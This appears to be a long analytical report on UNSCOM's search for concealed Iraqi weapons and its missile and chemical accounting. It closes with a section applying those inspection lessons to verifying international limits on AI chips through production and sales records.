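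Ekéus said in Baghdad, "I am convinced there is no standoff after these talks," according to Reuters' *Iraq agrees to grant United Nations arms experts immediate access*. Twenty-four days later, Iraqi officials stopped the next team on its way to a site because the road ran through what they called a presidential area. The United Nations' October *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) records that Aziz then offered to accompany the inspectors himself, and that they got in on 21 July. The site belonged to the Special Republican Guard and handled transport and communications.

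Iraq conceded that vehicles near the site might have looked suspicious, but said they had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles. The inspectors asked to see the pillars, which could have settled the matter quickly if they existed. In August Iraq refused, and General Amer Rashid declared the subject of vehicle movements closed. When the inspectors went back to the site that month, Iraq kept them waiting, turned away their helicopter and let at least two vehicles drive off.

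### The presidential sites

Iraq refused access to three more sites on 10 and 12 June 1997. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Aziz wrote to the Council that the inspectors were trying to enter places important to Iraq's "sovereignty or national security". He said that he and Ekéus had agreed the previous October to work through the missile, chemical and biological files in turn. He preferred an argument about old weapons to a search of the security services because the argument was more likely to end.

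Butler, an Australian diplomat, took over from Ekéus in July. In September an inspection team obtained a Special Security document about biological equipment and materials with both civilian and military uses. They tried to follow it up at a Special Security site, but Iraq kept them out because the site was in a presidential area. Over the next months Iraq insisted that such areas were entirely closed to inspectors. In January 1998 it stopped another concealment inspection after one day. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who had planned many of the searches, led that inspection. Iraq accused him of spying.

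The United States and Britain were preparing to bomb Iraq, possibly within days, when the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad. On 23 February he and Aziz signed a seven-point memorandum. Diamond and Leklem report in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* that the memorandum opened eight presidential sites under special procedures, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors.

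The Washington Institute criticised the memorandum because it obliged UNSCOM to respect Iraq's "national security, sovereignty, and dignity", which Iraq could use as an excuse to keep obstructing. The institute also thought Iraq would learn that blocking inspectors worked. This second criticism was stronger, because Iraq had refused access for three months and come away with better terms than before. When inspectors and diplomats toured the eight sites that spring, they found no weapons and largely empty buildings, which proved little because Iraq had had months to clear them.

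### What the searches found

UNSCOM never caught the security units with a forbidden weapon. According to its own history, Iraq would ultimately block a search rather than let inspectors find a weapon. At the sites they did enter, inspectors regularly found files missing, rooms emptied and computers wiped.

The inspectors did find some documents. In March 1998 a team obtained the record of a February 1993 meeting at a factory that had made missile launchers. Staff there had agreed to move documents to "alternative sites" and destroy "soiled" ones, but keep the commercial files. Iraq had always said that the factory handed over all its documents for destruction by October 1991. In July 1998 inspectors found the air force document that officials then took from them.

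Interviews produced more. Iraqi officials admitted in 1996 that officers of the Special Republican Guard had guarded the farm's papers between 1991 and 1995 and had helped to hide the most important tools and components of all the major missile projects. They said that other papers had been burned at a second farm only days before the handover. In July 1998 they admitted that they had misled UNSCOM for two years about how they destroyed their missile-engine parts. UNSCOM noted that it learned something even from witnesses whom Iraq had coached heavily.

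UNSCOM had strong proof that a concealment organisation had existed until 1995, and the gyroscope shipment showed that smuggling had continued until that autumn. For later years it had only the convoys, the wiped computers and informants' reports. Towards the end, several informants named Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, as head of the committee in charge. Their accounts agreed on the main points, but UNSCOM could not check them. In June 1998 Butler told the Council that the inspections had been inconclusive and had come at "a considerable political cost".

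### Whose intelligence was it?

UNSCOM could not have carried out these searches with its own resources, because it had no spy planes, listening service or agents. Governments even supplied and maintained its cameras and sensors. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the Allied commission that tried to disarm Germany in the 1920s. Neither body had intelligence of its own, and in both cases the inspected state could defy the inspectors while disputing their impartiality.

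The searches of 1996 made this dependence more dangerous, because information that might help an inspector find a missile might also help an air force kill Saddam. The radio traffic of the Special Republican Guard could reveal where he was, and a map of its barracks could serve as a list of targets. Photographs of a calutron magnet, by contrast, are of little use to anyone planning a coup. UNSCOM could promise to use the information only for disarmament, but it could not make that promise for the governments that collected and analysed it.

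In September 1996 Iraq's foreign minister repeated an accusation that the United States was using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence. Ekéus called it baseless, but press reports in early 1999 supported it. On 8 January 1999 the New York Times and the Washington Post cited American officials who acknowledged that the United States had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM. In March the Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the commission's camera network without telling its leaders, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications.

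Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone and said it had accepted help from governments only to disarm Iraq. Ritter had resigned in August 1998, complaining that Washington and the Security Council kept restraining his searches. He said the eavesdropping began as a legitimate UNSCOM operation, but that in 1998 the Americans took it over and stopped sharing the results properly. In 2002 Ekéus told Swedish radio that the United States had tried to use the inspections for its own purposes, including finding out where Saddam was, and that he had resisted.

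These statements can be reconciled. UNSCOM's mandate allowed it to seek information about hidden weapons from any government, and to eavesdrop on the people it suspected of hiding them. Butler could honestly deny that his staff were spies because, according to the newspaper, the equipment was hidden from him too. Iraq's accusation was right about the American government, though Iraq also used it to avoid questions that UNSCOM was entitled to ask.

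The disclosures came after the inspections had ended, so they cannot have caused the Council's split over sanctions. At the UN's *Security Council 3672nd meeting*, on 12 June 1996, a speaker who supported the demand for access already looked forward to "finalizing the disarmament file". The Washington Institute describes growing unease among some permanent members about UNSCOM's tough approach and the military action it might lead to. The disclosures did make it almost impossible to send UNSCOM back, because governments that had defended its independence could no longer do so with confidence.

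### December 1998

The inspectors returned for a last month after Iraq promised on 14 November 1998 to cooperate fully. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had not kept its promise. The online encyclopaedia entry *United Nations Special Commission on Iraq* quotes him conceding that, in statistical terms, most monitoring visits had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation. But Iraq had held up some inspections while it cleared buildings, and it had still not produced the documents he wanted.

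Butler withdrew his staff, and on 16 December American and British forces began four days of air strikes while the Council was still discussing his report. Their targets included buildings of the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard. Iraq saw this as confirmation of its claim since 1996 that the inspectors were choosing targets. The target list does not prove that claim, because the attackers had plenty of other sources, but after the bombing hardly anyone could persuade Iraq otherwise. Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China abstained when the Council voted to create UNMOVIC a year later.

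UNSCOM was right to open the inquiry, because the Council could not have believed its account of what remained if it had ignored four years of successful deception. But it got its best results from interviews, old photographs and purchasing leads, which caused fewer crises. The raids on the security units led to most of the confrontations and produced a few useful documents. After the summer of 1996, Iraq knew exactly what the inspectors were trying to do, and they learned very little from being blocked at another gate.

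The raids also did harm because outsiders read too much into them. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), Iraq was largely disarmed by then, but nobody outside the country was convinced. American analysts assumed that a government that lied and stalled must have weapons to hide. A later CIA review, quoted by PJ Media (2012), found that analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed, and that its statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate".

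The raids endangered a monitoring system that was working. By 1998 UNSCOM was monitoring more than 300 sites and was mostly satisfied with the results. With that monitoring in place, a hidden store of old papers was a tolerable risk, because Iraq would have had to build something before the papers became dangerous, and inspectors had a fair chance of noticing. After 16 December no inspectors were there to notice, and for almost four years governments had to guess whether Iraq was building anything. Gentler inspections might not have saved UNSCOM, since Saddam had come to doubt that any amount of cooperation would end the sanctions and might have thrown the inspectors out anyway.

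## Counting what was left and judging the work complete

UNSCOM sent the Security Council its final tallies in January 1999, a month after its inspectors had left Iraq. The tally for imported missiles was the best, and inspectors had a better chance of completing a material balance for these than for any of Iraq's other weapons. Missiles are large, carry serial numbers and leave wreckage, and the supplier had given UNSCOM delivery records that Iraq could not alter.

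### The balance for 819 missiles

Inspectors listed everything that could have happened to a missile, asked Iraq how many missiles fell into each category, and looked for evidence beyond Iraq's own statements. The table shows the results, taken from the UNSCOM account that Türk and van Walsum circulated.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
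| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed some firings |
| Used in tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed some tests |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; remains of 83 engines |
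| Total | 819 | |

The numbers add up exactly, but that proves little, because Iraq supplied them and could make them balance. UNSCOM had physical evidence for 131 of the 819 missiles, or 16 per cent, having watched the destruction of 48 and identified the remains of 83 others. For the rest it relied on Iraqi documents and whatever outside confirmation it could get. In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 were "effectively accounted for".

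UNSCOM concentrated on counting missiles, launchers, warheads and the propellants that only these missiles could use. If those tallies balanced, it was prepared to treat guidance instruments and support vehicles as secondary. Inspectors could also check the tallies against each other, since a hidden missile is useless without a launcher. Iraq had imported eleven mobile launchers, one of them for training. Inspectors supervised the destruction of six, and by August 1997 they had identified remains of the other five. Kamel had said in 1995 that Iraq was still hiding two launchers. If he meant imported ones, either he was wrong or Iraq had destroyed them since.

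An inventory that Iraq produced in late 1995 also listed seven Iraqi-built missiles. Iraq said these were training missiles, or perhaps only engines, and inspectors found no remains of them. The Australian Parliament's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* adds the seven to the total and reports nine of 826 missiles unaccounted for. The nine include two imported missiles that certainly existed and the seven that may never have been complete.

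### What Iraq destroyed in secret

According to Iraqi statements in UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), Hussein Kamel ordered the secret destruction in early July 1991. Iraqi teams blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert, melted components in foundries and disposed of the propellant. Iraq later said it had wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". The destroyed items still complicated and prolonged UNSCOM's work for the next seven years. In July 1991 inspectors were already watching Iraq destroy 48 missiles, and they could have counted the other 85 in a few more days if Iraq had presented them too.

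Iraq told the Security Council in November 1997 that it had kept no written or visual records of the destruction because it had not expected to have to prove it to anybody. But in 1995 it had handed over inventories of what it had destroyed. The component lists disagreed with Iraq's own declarations, and Iraq could not explain the differences.

Inspectors therefore excavated the missile remains in 1996 and 1997, looking above all for engines. Each missile has only one, so counting engines avoids counting the same missile twice from scattered pieces. The inspectors wanted foreign laboratories to examine the remains, but Iraq agreed only in March 1997, after a three-month stand-off, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*. Investigators could compare the remains with the supplier's serial numbers, and tests could show whether an engine had ever run. Without such tests, Iraq could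 have buried used engines from old test flights and kept the same number of working missiles.

Warheads were harder to account for. By June 1998 inspectors had dug at every site Iraq named. Iraq said it had destroyed 45 "special" warheads, built for chemical or biological agents, and the inspectors identified between 43 and 45 of them. They could not find remains of about 50 conventional warheads, half imported and half made in Iraq, and Iraq could not explain why.

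Finding the pieces did not confirm Iraq's account of the destruction either. Iraq said it had blown up 15 special warheads at a site called Nibai on 9 July 1991. An aerial photograph from that day shows no warheads there and no sign of an explosion. The wreckage also conflicted with Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 15 biological warheads all at once. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some biological warheads beyond July, and reasoned that anyone who kept warheads would probably have kept missiles to carry them. Iraq repeatedly named places where it said it had hidden the warheads before destroying them, most recently in December 1998, but UNSCOM could not confirm these locations.

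Destroyed propellant left no engines or serial numbers to match. Iraq said it had disposed of 137 tonnes of missile fuel and 407 tonnes of oxidiser, the chemical the fuel burns with, but produced no documents to support this. UNSCOM argued that because the propellant worked only in Scud-type missiles, any hidden propellant would suggest hidden missiles. The argument is sound, but the missing documents were not evidence that Iraq had hidden any propellant.

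### Ninety-one ingots

The parts for Iraq's home-built missile engines were the hardest to account for. Iraq said it had blown up some of them in the desert and melted the rest. Inspectors dug at the desert sites and found far fewer parts than the Iraqi lists contained. Iraq then said its staff had dug up most of the missing parts in the spring of 1992 and melted those too. Inspectors looked for the ingots. When these did not account for the parts, Iraq said it had thrown the remainder into rivers. In July 1998 inspectors searched the rivers and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes Iraq had declared.

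By then UNSCOM had given up counting parts and was weighing metal instead. Iraq said it had melted 77 tonnes, but the 91 ingots it presented weighed 89 tonnes. The extra 12 tonnes were not reassuring, because the same foundries had been melting other scrap at the time. Only 24 of the ingots contained recognisable traces of engine parts. Iraq had imported 35 turbopumps, which force propellant into the engine, but the ingots contained evidence of only three.

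A melted pump has no serial number, and nobody can tell from an ingot whether Iraq melted 35 pumps or 20, so more inspectors or better instruments could not have settled the count. Honest records from 1991 might have settled it, but inspectors would have had to check any that Iraq produced so late against the same ingots.

UNSCOM resorted to assessing what Iraq had been able to build. International experts it brought to Baghdad in July 1998 judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines but still had production problems. They also judged that Iraq could not make gyroscopes for its missiles, or even assemble them from foreign parts. These estimates put an upper limit on how many home-built missiles Iraq could have hidden, although the parts themselves remained unaccounted for.

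### Watching for new work

A material balance depends on knowing what Iraq had in 1991. In ongoing monitoring, inspectors start from what they can see for themselves and check for changes, so it can work even if the old totals are wrong.

After Iraq accepted the monitoring plans in November 1993, teams carried out baseline inspections. According to UNMOVIC, these identified Iraq's dual-use factories, equipment and materials. Inspectors checked them against Iraq's declarations and installed cameras and other sensors. They also tagged important machines so that a later team could tell whether a machine was still there and still doing the same job. Teams based in Baghdad then kept revisiting the sites, watched them from helicopters, and took air and soil samples that their own laboratory could analyse. By 1998 the Baghdad centre had up to 100 staff.

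Monitoring let UNSCOM be more lenient about equipment. For years Iraq insisted that a project to copy the Scud's engine had been about welding techniques for agricultural pumps. UNSCOM traced more than a hundred of the project's machines, and in February 1995 it decided what to do with them:

- Iraq had to destroy five, including furnaces and metal-forming machines used for combustion chambers.
- Inspectors tagged eleven others, such as specialised welding machines, and banned their use in missile work.
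- Iraq could keep the rest for civilian use, because similar machines were easy to find elsewhere in the country.

Even so, Iraq held out against the decision until July.

UNMOVIC gives monitoring too much credit. It writes that monitoring halted the missile projects Iraq had tried to hide in 1992 and 1993, and that Iraq did forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there. But Iraq was still smuggling in gyroscopes in 1995, after monitoring had begun. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led body that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that in 1997 Iraq resumed converting anti-aircraft missiles into ballistic ones, despite an UNSCOM restriction, and cancelled the project in 1998. Iraq also greatly enlarged Al Hakam between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors still had no proof of what the plant was for. Monitoring can show that a site is growing,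 but inspectors cannot judge whether the growth matters until they know what the site is for.

Iraq did not gain a new forbidden missile force from this work while the monitors were present. After they left, its missile engineers became bolder and drew up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though none reached production. They also restored equipment that UNSCOM had listed as destroyed but had in effect only disabled, some of it for making solid rocket fuel.

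Chemical weapons provide weaker evidence that monitoring deterred Iraq, because Iraq did not resume making them even in the four years without inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group attributes this to Iraq's wish to end sanctions and its fear of attack. Monitoring was one of several restraints. It also led Iraq to set up a national system for tracking its dual-use chemical equipment, which the government could have used to gather the equipment quickly for a weapons programme.

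### Three verdicts before the war

UNSCOM's report of January 1999 stated that nobody could verify Iraq's claim to have no weapons, but it did not accuse Iraq of having any. UNSCOM had already had to withdraw its favourable report of June 1995. Even with 817 of 819 missiles accounted for, it would not declare the missile issue settled a second time on the basis of Iraqi documents.

The Security Council had meanwhile asked a panel of experts, chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim, to assess the state of Iraq's disarmament. In March 1999 the panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", though important questions remained. It thought the greater danger was that Iraq might rebuild while no inspectors were there, so it recommended merging disarmament with monitoring. Inspectors could then pursue the old questions while watching for new work.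 This was the most sensible of the proposals for ending the search, because it accepted that some questions might never be answered and made that uncertainty tolerable by keeping inspectors in the country.

The IAEA was in a stronger position. It had removed the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium in February 1994, and a nuclear programme cannot do much without such material. In February 1999 it reported no sign of any meaningful amount left in Iraq, but said it could not be absolutely certain.

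UNMOVIC, whose inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, completed its own list of open questions on 6 March 2003. It had gone through a database of about a million entries, identified about 100 unresolved issues, and grouped them into 29 clusters. For each cluster it set out the history, its assessment and the steps Iraq could take to settle the matter. Stating these steps in advance was meant to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the old ones. Most issues were open because convincing evidence was lacking, and only a few because the evidence contradicted Iraq's account. Where Iraq could never supply an answer, UNMOVIC suggested that monitoring might make up for it.

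UNMOVIC also found a real violation, Iraq's new Al Samoud-2 missile. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 disclosed that the missile had flown beyond the 150-kilometre limit at least 13 times. After UNMOVIC ruled it forbidden, Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud-2 missiles under supervision in early March 2003. On 7 March the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Less than two weeks later the United States and Britain went to war, arguing that Iraq still had forbidden weapons.

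### What the searchers found

Unlike any inspectors before it, the Iraq Survey Group held Iraq's former leaders in custody, read captured files and went wherever it liked. Its first head was David Kay, who had led the chase at Falluja. In the group's *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*, he said that earlier inspectors had to judge Iraq from incomplete and often false information, but warned that much of the evidence was by then "irretrievably lost". The main findings came out in 2004 under his successor, Charles Duelfer. The table lists the inspectors' open questions alongside the findings in the group's *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion chapters.

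| Weapons | What inspectors had left open | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | 2 imported and 7 Iraqi-made missiles, about 50 warheads, over 500 tonnes of propellant | No evidence that Iraq kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991 |
| Chemical | Thousands of munitions; how much VX Iraq had made | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and did not resume production; a few old munitions remained |
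| Biological | Nearly everything, since no reliable balance existed | Iraq apparently destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992 and gave up the programme in late 1995 |
| Nuclear | Whether small amounts of material or equipment remained hidden | The programme ended in 1991 and Iraq did not restart it |

The inspectors had therefore eliminated the programmes, or prompted Iraq to do so, much more completely than they could prove. The work they learned of late, such as the biological programme and Iraq's attempts to build missile engines, had mostly taken place before 1991. The large stocks that governments still suspected in 2003 did not exist, and neither did the supposed mobile factories for biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group's *Biological Warfare* concludes that two captured trailers, which some had taken for such factories, were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

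The group also came close to solving the puzzle of the missing missiles. The Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes an Iraqi file that lists all 819 by serial number, with what happened to each. Iraq had apparently prepared it for a meeting with UNSCOM's experts in early 1998 but never handed it over. The file accounts for 816 and tries to explain the other three:

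- *Missile 853667.* Iraqi records said that a different engine, 878426, had flown in a test in December 1990. But its remains turned up among the secretly destroyed missiles, and tests showed that it had never run. Engineers had evidently used the engine from 853667 for the flight instead.
- *Missile 853648.* In 1992 a part linked to this missile was among the debris of the secret destruction. When the Iraqis checked again in 1996, they could not find it.
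- *Missile 866417.* In 1992 the debris included a nozzle with a partly illegible number that matched no missile delivered to Iraq. It too had disappeared by 1996.

The Iraq Survey Group accepted the explanation for the first missile and considered the accounts of the other two incomplete. That leaves two missing missiles, the same number as UNSCOM had in 1997. Most likely, both had been in the scrap heap and somebody lost the pieces. The file also suggests that Iraq itself did not know the answer when it made its declaration. Instead of matching serial numbers, officials had questioned more than 100 soldiers and others who had seen the missiles or claimed to have. The figures that UNSCOM was examining for deception were therefore partly the result of bad memories.

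Some of the missing items were real. Iraq had reported losing 550 artillery shells filled with mustard shortly after the Gulf War, and argued that the contents would have spoiled. But inspectors sampled a dozen mustard shells found at an old storage site and found that the agent was still 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years, so UNSCOM was right not to dismiss the lost shells. After the invasion, searchers and soldiers did find old chemical munitions left over from Iraq's huge wartime arsenal, and Arms Control Today's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* reports that the Iraq Survey Group expected more to turn up. The group judged that these degraded munitions posed no significant military threat, although insurgents had used two in attacks.

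Digging could still narrow some gaps as late as 2003. That year UNMOVIC verified the destruction of 128 bombs of the type Iraq had filled with biological agents. The Iraq Survey Group later judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the 157 bombs it said it had filled, leaving up to 25 unaccounted for. The figure of 157 was uncertain, and the contents of any surviving bomb would probably have decayed.

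Inspectors had missed some things. Iraq's intelligence service ran laboratories around Baghdad that worked on poisons for assassinations and tested them on people. Iraq never declared these laboratories, and neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC knew they existed. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence linking them to military weapons. One official had kept bacterial cultures from the old programme until 2003, and two enrichment scientists had kept documents and equipment in case the work resumed. These finds qualify UNMOVIC's claim that a state cannot hide programmes "in their entirety" from good inspectors. A large programme with factories and suppliers is hard to hide completely, but inspectors may never find a few laboratories or a box of cultures.

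The Iraq Survey Group's evidence had weaknesses too. Many detainees feared prosecution and blamed people who were dead or abroad. Looters had emptied sites, and Iraq had too much ordinary ammunition for anyone to examine it all. Duelfer told a Senate committee that in his judgment "retained stocks do not exist", RFE/RL reported, but that he could not answer every question definitively. He could not fully prove that nothing was left, even with the government gone and the country occupied.

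His finding that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended became a new argument about the war. The group found no written plan and inferred the intention from what officials said about him. Demetrius Perricos, then UNMOVIC's head, objected in the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons* that the end of sanctions would not have left Saddam free to rearm, because the Council had ordered indefinite monitoring. The resolutions did require this, but it is much less certain that the Council would have enforced them for years against a richer Iraq.

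### How a remainder became a stockpile

The central mistake was to treat "unaccounted for" as "hidden", when a remainder can also come from miscounting. Two missing missiles out of 819 is only 0.2 per cent. If Iraqi units had miscounted the missiles they fired at Iran by 1 per cent, the error would have been five missiles. Other sources disagreed with Iraq over a small number of the missiles fired in 1991.

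Items that inspectors cannot account for can still be good evidence of concealment. Too much growth medium was missing for a clerical error to explain, and inspectors had other reasons to suspect Al Hakam. The missing missiles were weaker evidence because there were few of them, nothing found at sites or learned from suppliers suggested that Iraq still had them, and UNSCOM had identified remains of every imported launcher that it had not seen destroyed.

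Estimates of hidden missiles nevertheless lasted for years. *The Report* of the Iraq Inquiry records that in January 1992 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee put Iraq's holdings at around 100, while admitting that it did not know the true figure. This was a good estimate of what Iraq had left out of its April 1991 declaration, since Iraq admitted to 89 more missiles in March 1992. The analysts had correctly detected that the declaration was false, but they had no way of seeing that Iraq had already destroyed the missiles.

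Later claims had less to support them. A defector said in 1996 that he believed Saddam had kept about 40 missiles, and a US government paper of 1998 stated that Iraq maintained a small force. The US Department of Defense, which cites both, also writes that UNSCOM had concluded by 1996 that Iraq had built 80 Scud-like missiles that inspectors could not locate. UNSCOM's final account gives a figure of about 80 for combustion chambers, more than 50 of which Iraq said it had rejected as unfit for an engine. If the claim of 80 missiles came from this figure, someone had counted engine parts as whole missiles.

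Iraq's record of lying made the mistake easier to make, but its officials also lied about things that no longer existed. Staff of the biological programme kept giving false accounts of how they had moved and destroyed their agents in 1991, and admitted this only several months after the 2003 war. Their lies about the destruction did not prove that the agents had survived.

By August 1998 Iraq and UNSCOM were each making a demand that the other could not meet. Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either show that Iraq was hiding weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because a government that hid its weapons well enough would pass that test. But UNSCOM required Iraq to prove that it had no weapons left, after Iraq had destroyed much of the proof. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

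### UNMOVIC's advice to later inspectors

UNMOVIC warns that Iraq's inspection regime is "unlikely to be a blue print" for others, especially the power to go anywhere at any time. The Security Council imposed that power on a country that had just lost a war, and backed it with sanctions and the threat of force. South Africa and Libya, by contrast, admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to check. Those inspections went smoothly, and other governments accepted the two countries' declarations. A state that has not lost a war is unlikely to accept Iraq's terms, so inspectors there will have to negotiate what they may see.

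For that negotiation, UNMOVIC also recommends a specific mandate, adjusted as problems arise, because both sides will exploit vague wording, as Iraq did with the UN's promise to respect its sovereignty. UNMOVIC wants inspectors to be visibly independent, so it changed its own practice by employing most of its staff directly instead of borrowing them from governments, and by accepting intelligence from governments without giving any in return.

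It also separated the people who planned and carried out inspections from those who assessed the findings. At UNSCOM the same small staff had done both. They knew the sites firsthand, but they were so busy preparing the next inspection that they had little time to study the results of earlier ones.

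## Finding undeclared AI chips through production and sales records

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres. It does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) puts the price of each chip at tens of thousands of dollars. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of Nvidia, an American company. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

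No international agreement limits AI chips. Researchers are studying such limits because governments may one day want to restrain the most dangerous AI work, and would probably do so only if they could check on each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, name two of the risks: AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and people could lose control of it. Building an advanced AI model takes thousands of chips running for months, and inspectors can count those chips, whereas the finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

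Under such an agreement, each government would declare its AI chips and where they are. A chip would be undeclared if the declaration should have included it but didn't, regardless of how the chip was obtained. This would apply even to a chip that Nvidia sold legally in California, if the United States left it out. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a chip smuggled there would comply with the agreement if China declared it. Smuggling cases still matter because they are the best available test of whether anybody can follow chips through sales records.

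### Who holds the records

Iraq bought from more than 200 suppliers, and inspectors spent years finding them. Far fewer companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. AI chips bring in about a third of TSMC's revenue (Morgan, 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Packaging plants join the memory to the processor, and companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the packaged chips into servers.

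TSMC records how many silicon wafers it processes, the packaging plant records how many stacks of memory it uses, and the server company records which serial numbers it ships and to whom. To hide chips at the factory, a government would need several companies, some of them abroad, to falsify their figures so that they still matched.

Inspectors could check a chipmaker's reported output against its memory purchases. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the maker reports ten million chips. It should have used 80 million stacks. If memory companies sold it 84 million, it had enough for another 500,000 chips. The extra stacks might be spares or have been spoiled at the packaging plant, so the surplus would not by itself prove that the maker had hidden any chips. But inspectors could ask the maker to account for the 4 million stacks, as they asked Iraq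 to account for its missing growth medium.

### A balance for ten million chips

Inspectors could draw up a balance for chips, as UNSCOM did for missiles. They would start with the number of chips made, then subtract those declared, exported, scrapped and in transit. The figures below are invented and describe a country that makes its own chips and imports none.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 10,000,000 |
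| Declared in data centres | 8,000,000 |
| Exported | 1,500,000 |
| Scrapped | 300,000 |
| In transit | 100,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The remaining 100,000 chips could be in a secret data centre, or they may never have existed, because a 1 per cent error in the production figure of 10 million is also 100,000 chips. An undercount would be worse. If the factories really made 10.1 million chips, 200,000 are missing and the inspectors know about only half of them.

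Errors in the other lines add to the uncertainty. If the numbers made and declared are each uncertain by 1 per cent, and the errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is the square root of 100,000² + 80,000², or about 128,000 chips. This calculation assumes that the errors are accidental, but a cheating government would falsify whichever line was hardest to check, which is probably scrap. Because some chips routinely fail, a factory could record good ones as rejects without attracting attention. Inspectors would therefore want to watch rejected chips being destroyed. Iraq destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and they later struggled to verify how many had been destroyed.

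Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. 100,000 chips would make twenty such groups. UNSCOM's best balance left two of 819 missiles unaccounted for. The same rate of error would leave about 24,000 of ten million chips unaccounted for, enough for nearly five groups.

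A balance that lists every serial number would help much more than one that only adds up totals. If 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors with the serial numbers could go to the last recorded owner of each chip, whereas with only a total they would have nowhere to start. They would also notice if somebody replaced new chips with old ones and kept the total the same.

### How many chips there are

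Outsiders can only estimate production. Josh You calculates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equalled that of about two million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. Shipments rose by about 65 per cent from the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth more powerful. Inspectors would therefore need a separate balance for each model.

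Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That implies a stock of about 22 million, but the rounding of "3 per cent" alone allows anything from 19 to 26 million. That range is wider than any amount inspectors might be looking for, so an agreement could not rely on estimates like these and would need the companies' own books.

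The stock has also multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A 1 per cent error on 22 million H100-equivalents is 220,000. After another year of such growth, it would be more than 700,000. UNSCOM had an easier task because the number of missiles Iraq had imported was fixed at 819.

### Why researchers would rather track chips than data centres

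Inspectors could instead look for the buildings where the chips are running, but Scher and Thiergart expect that to be less reliable. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and better distributed training methods will let many small sites work as one, so there may be no large site to find. The chip supply chain, however, is narrow enough to monitor. They recommend doing both, with more weight on tracking the chips.

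One plan is to locate the chips once, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and track them from then on. Inspectors could put cameras in the data centres, or the chips could report their own location. Distributed training strengthens the case for tracking chips but also makes it harder, because small groups of missing chips become useful to a cheat and the accounting of chips made and sold has to be more accurate.

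Baker and colleagues do not want to depend on any one method. They divide the problem into checking what governments declare and making sure that nothing is undeclared. For both, they propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
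- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify an agreement on its own, so a government would have to defeat all six. The redundancy is sensible, but the layers are less independent for finding hidden chips. Inspectors can attach a sensor only to a chip they have found. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the people who know the secret, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, and a government that chose a few loyal people could defeat both at once. They also expect governments to be able to get around the technical layers until research has gone much further, so the methods that rely on people will be available soonest.

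### Buyers who were not the real users

Sales records show who first bought a chip, but Epoch AI's study of smuggling suggests they can reveal little about where it ends up. Every known diversion went through middlemen. The study lists a dozen cases from indictments and press reports, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the true amount smuggled to China was about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

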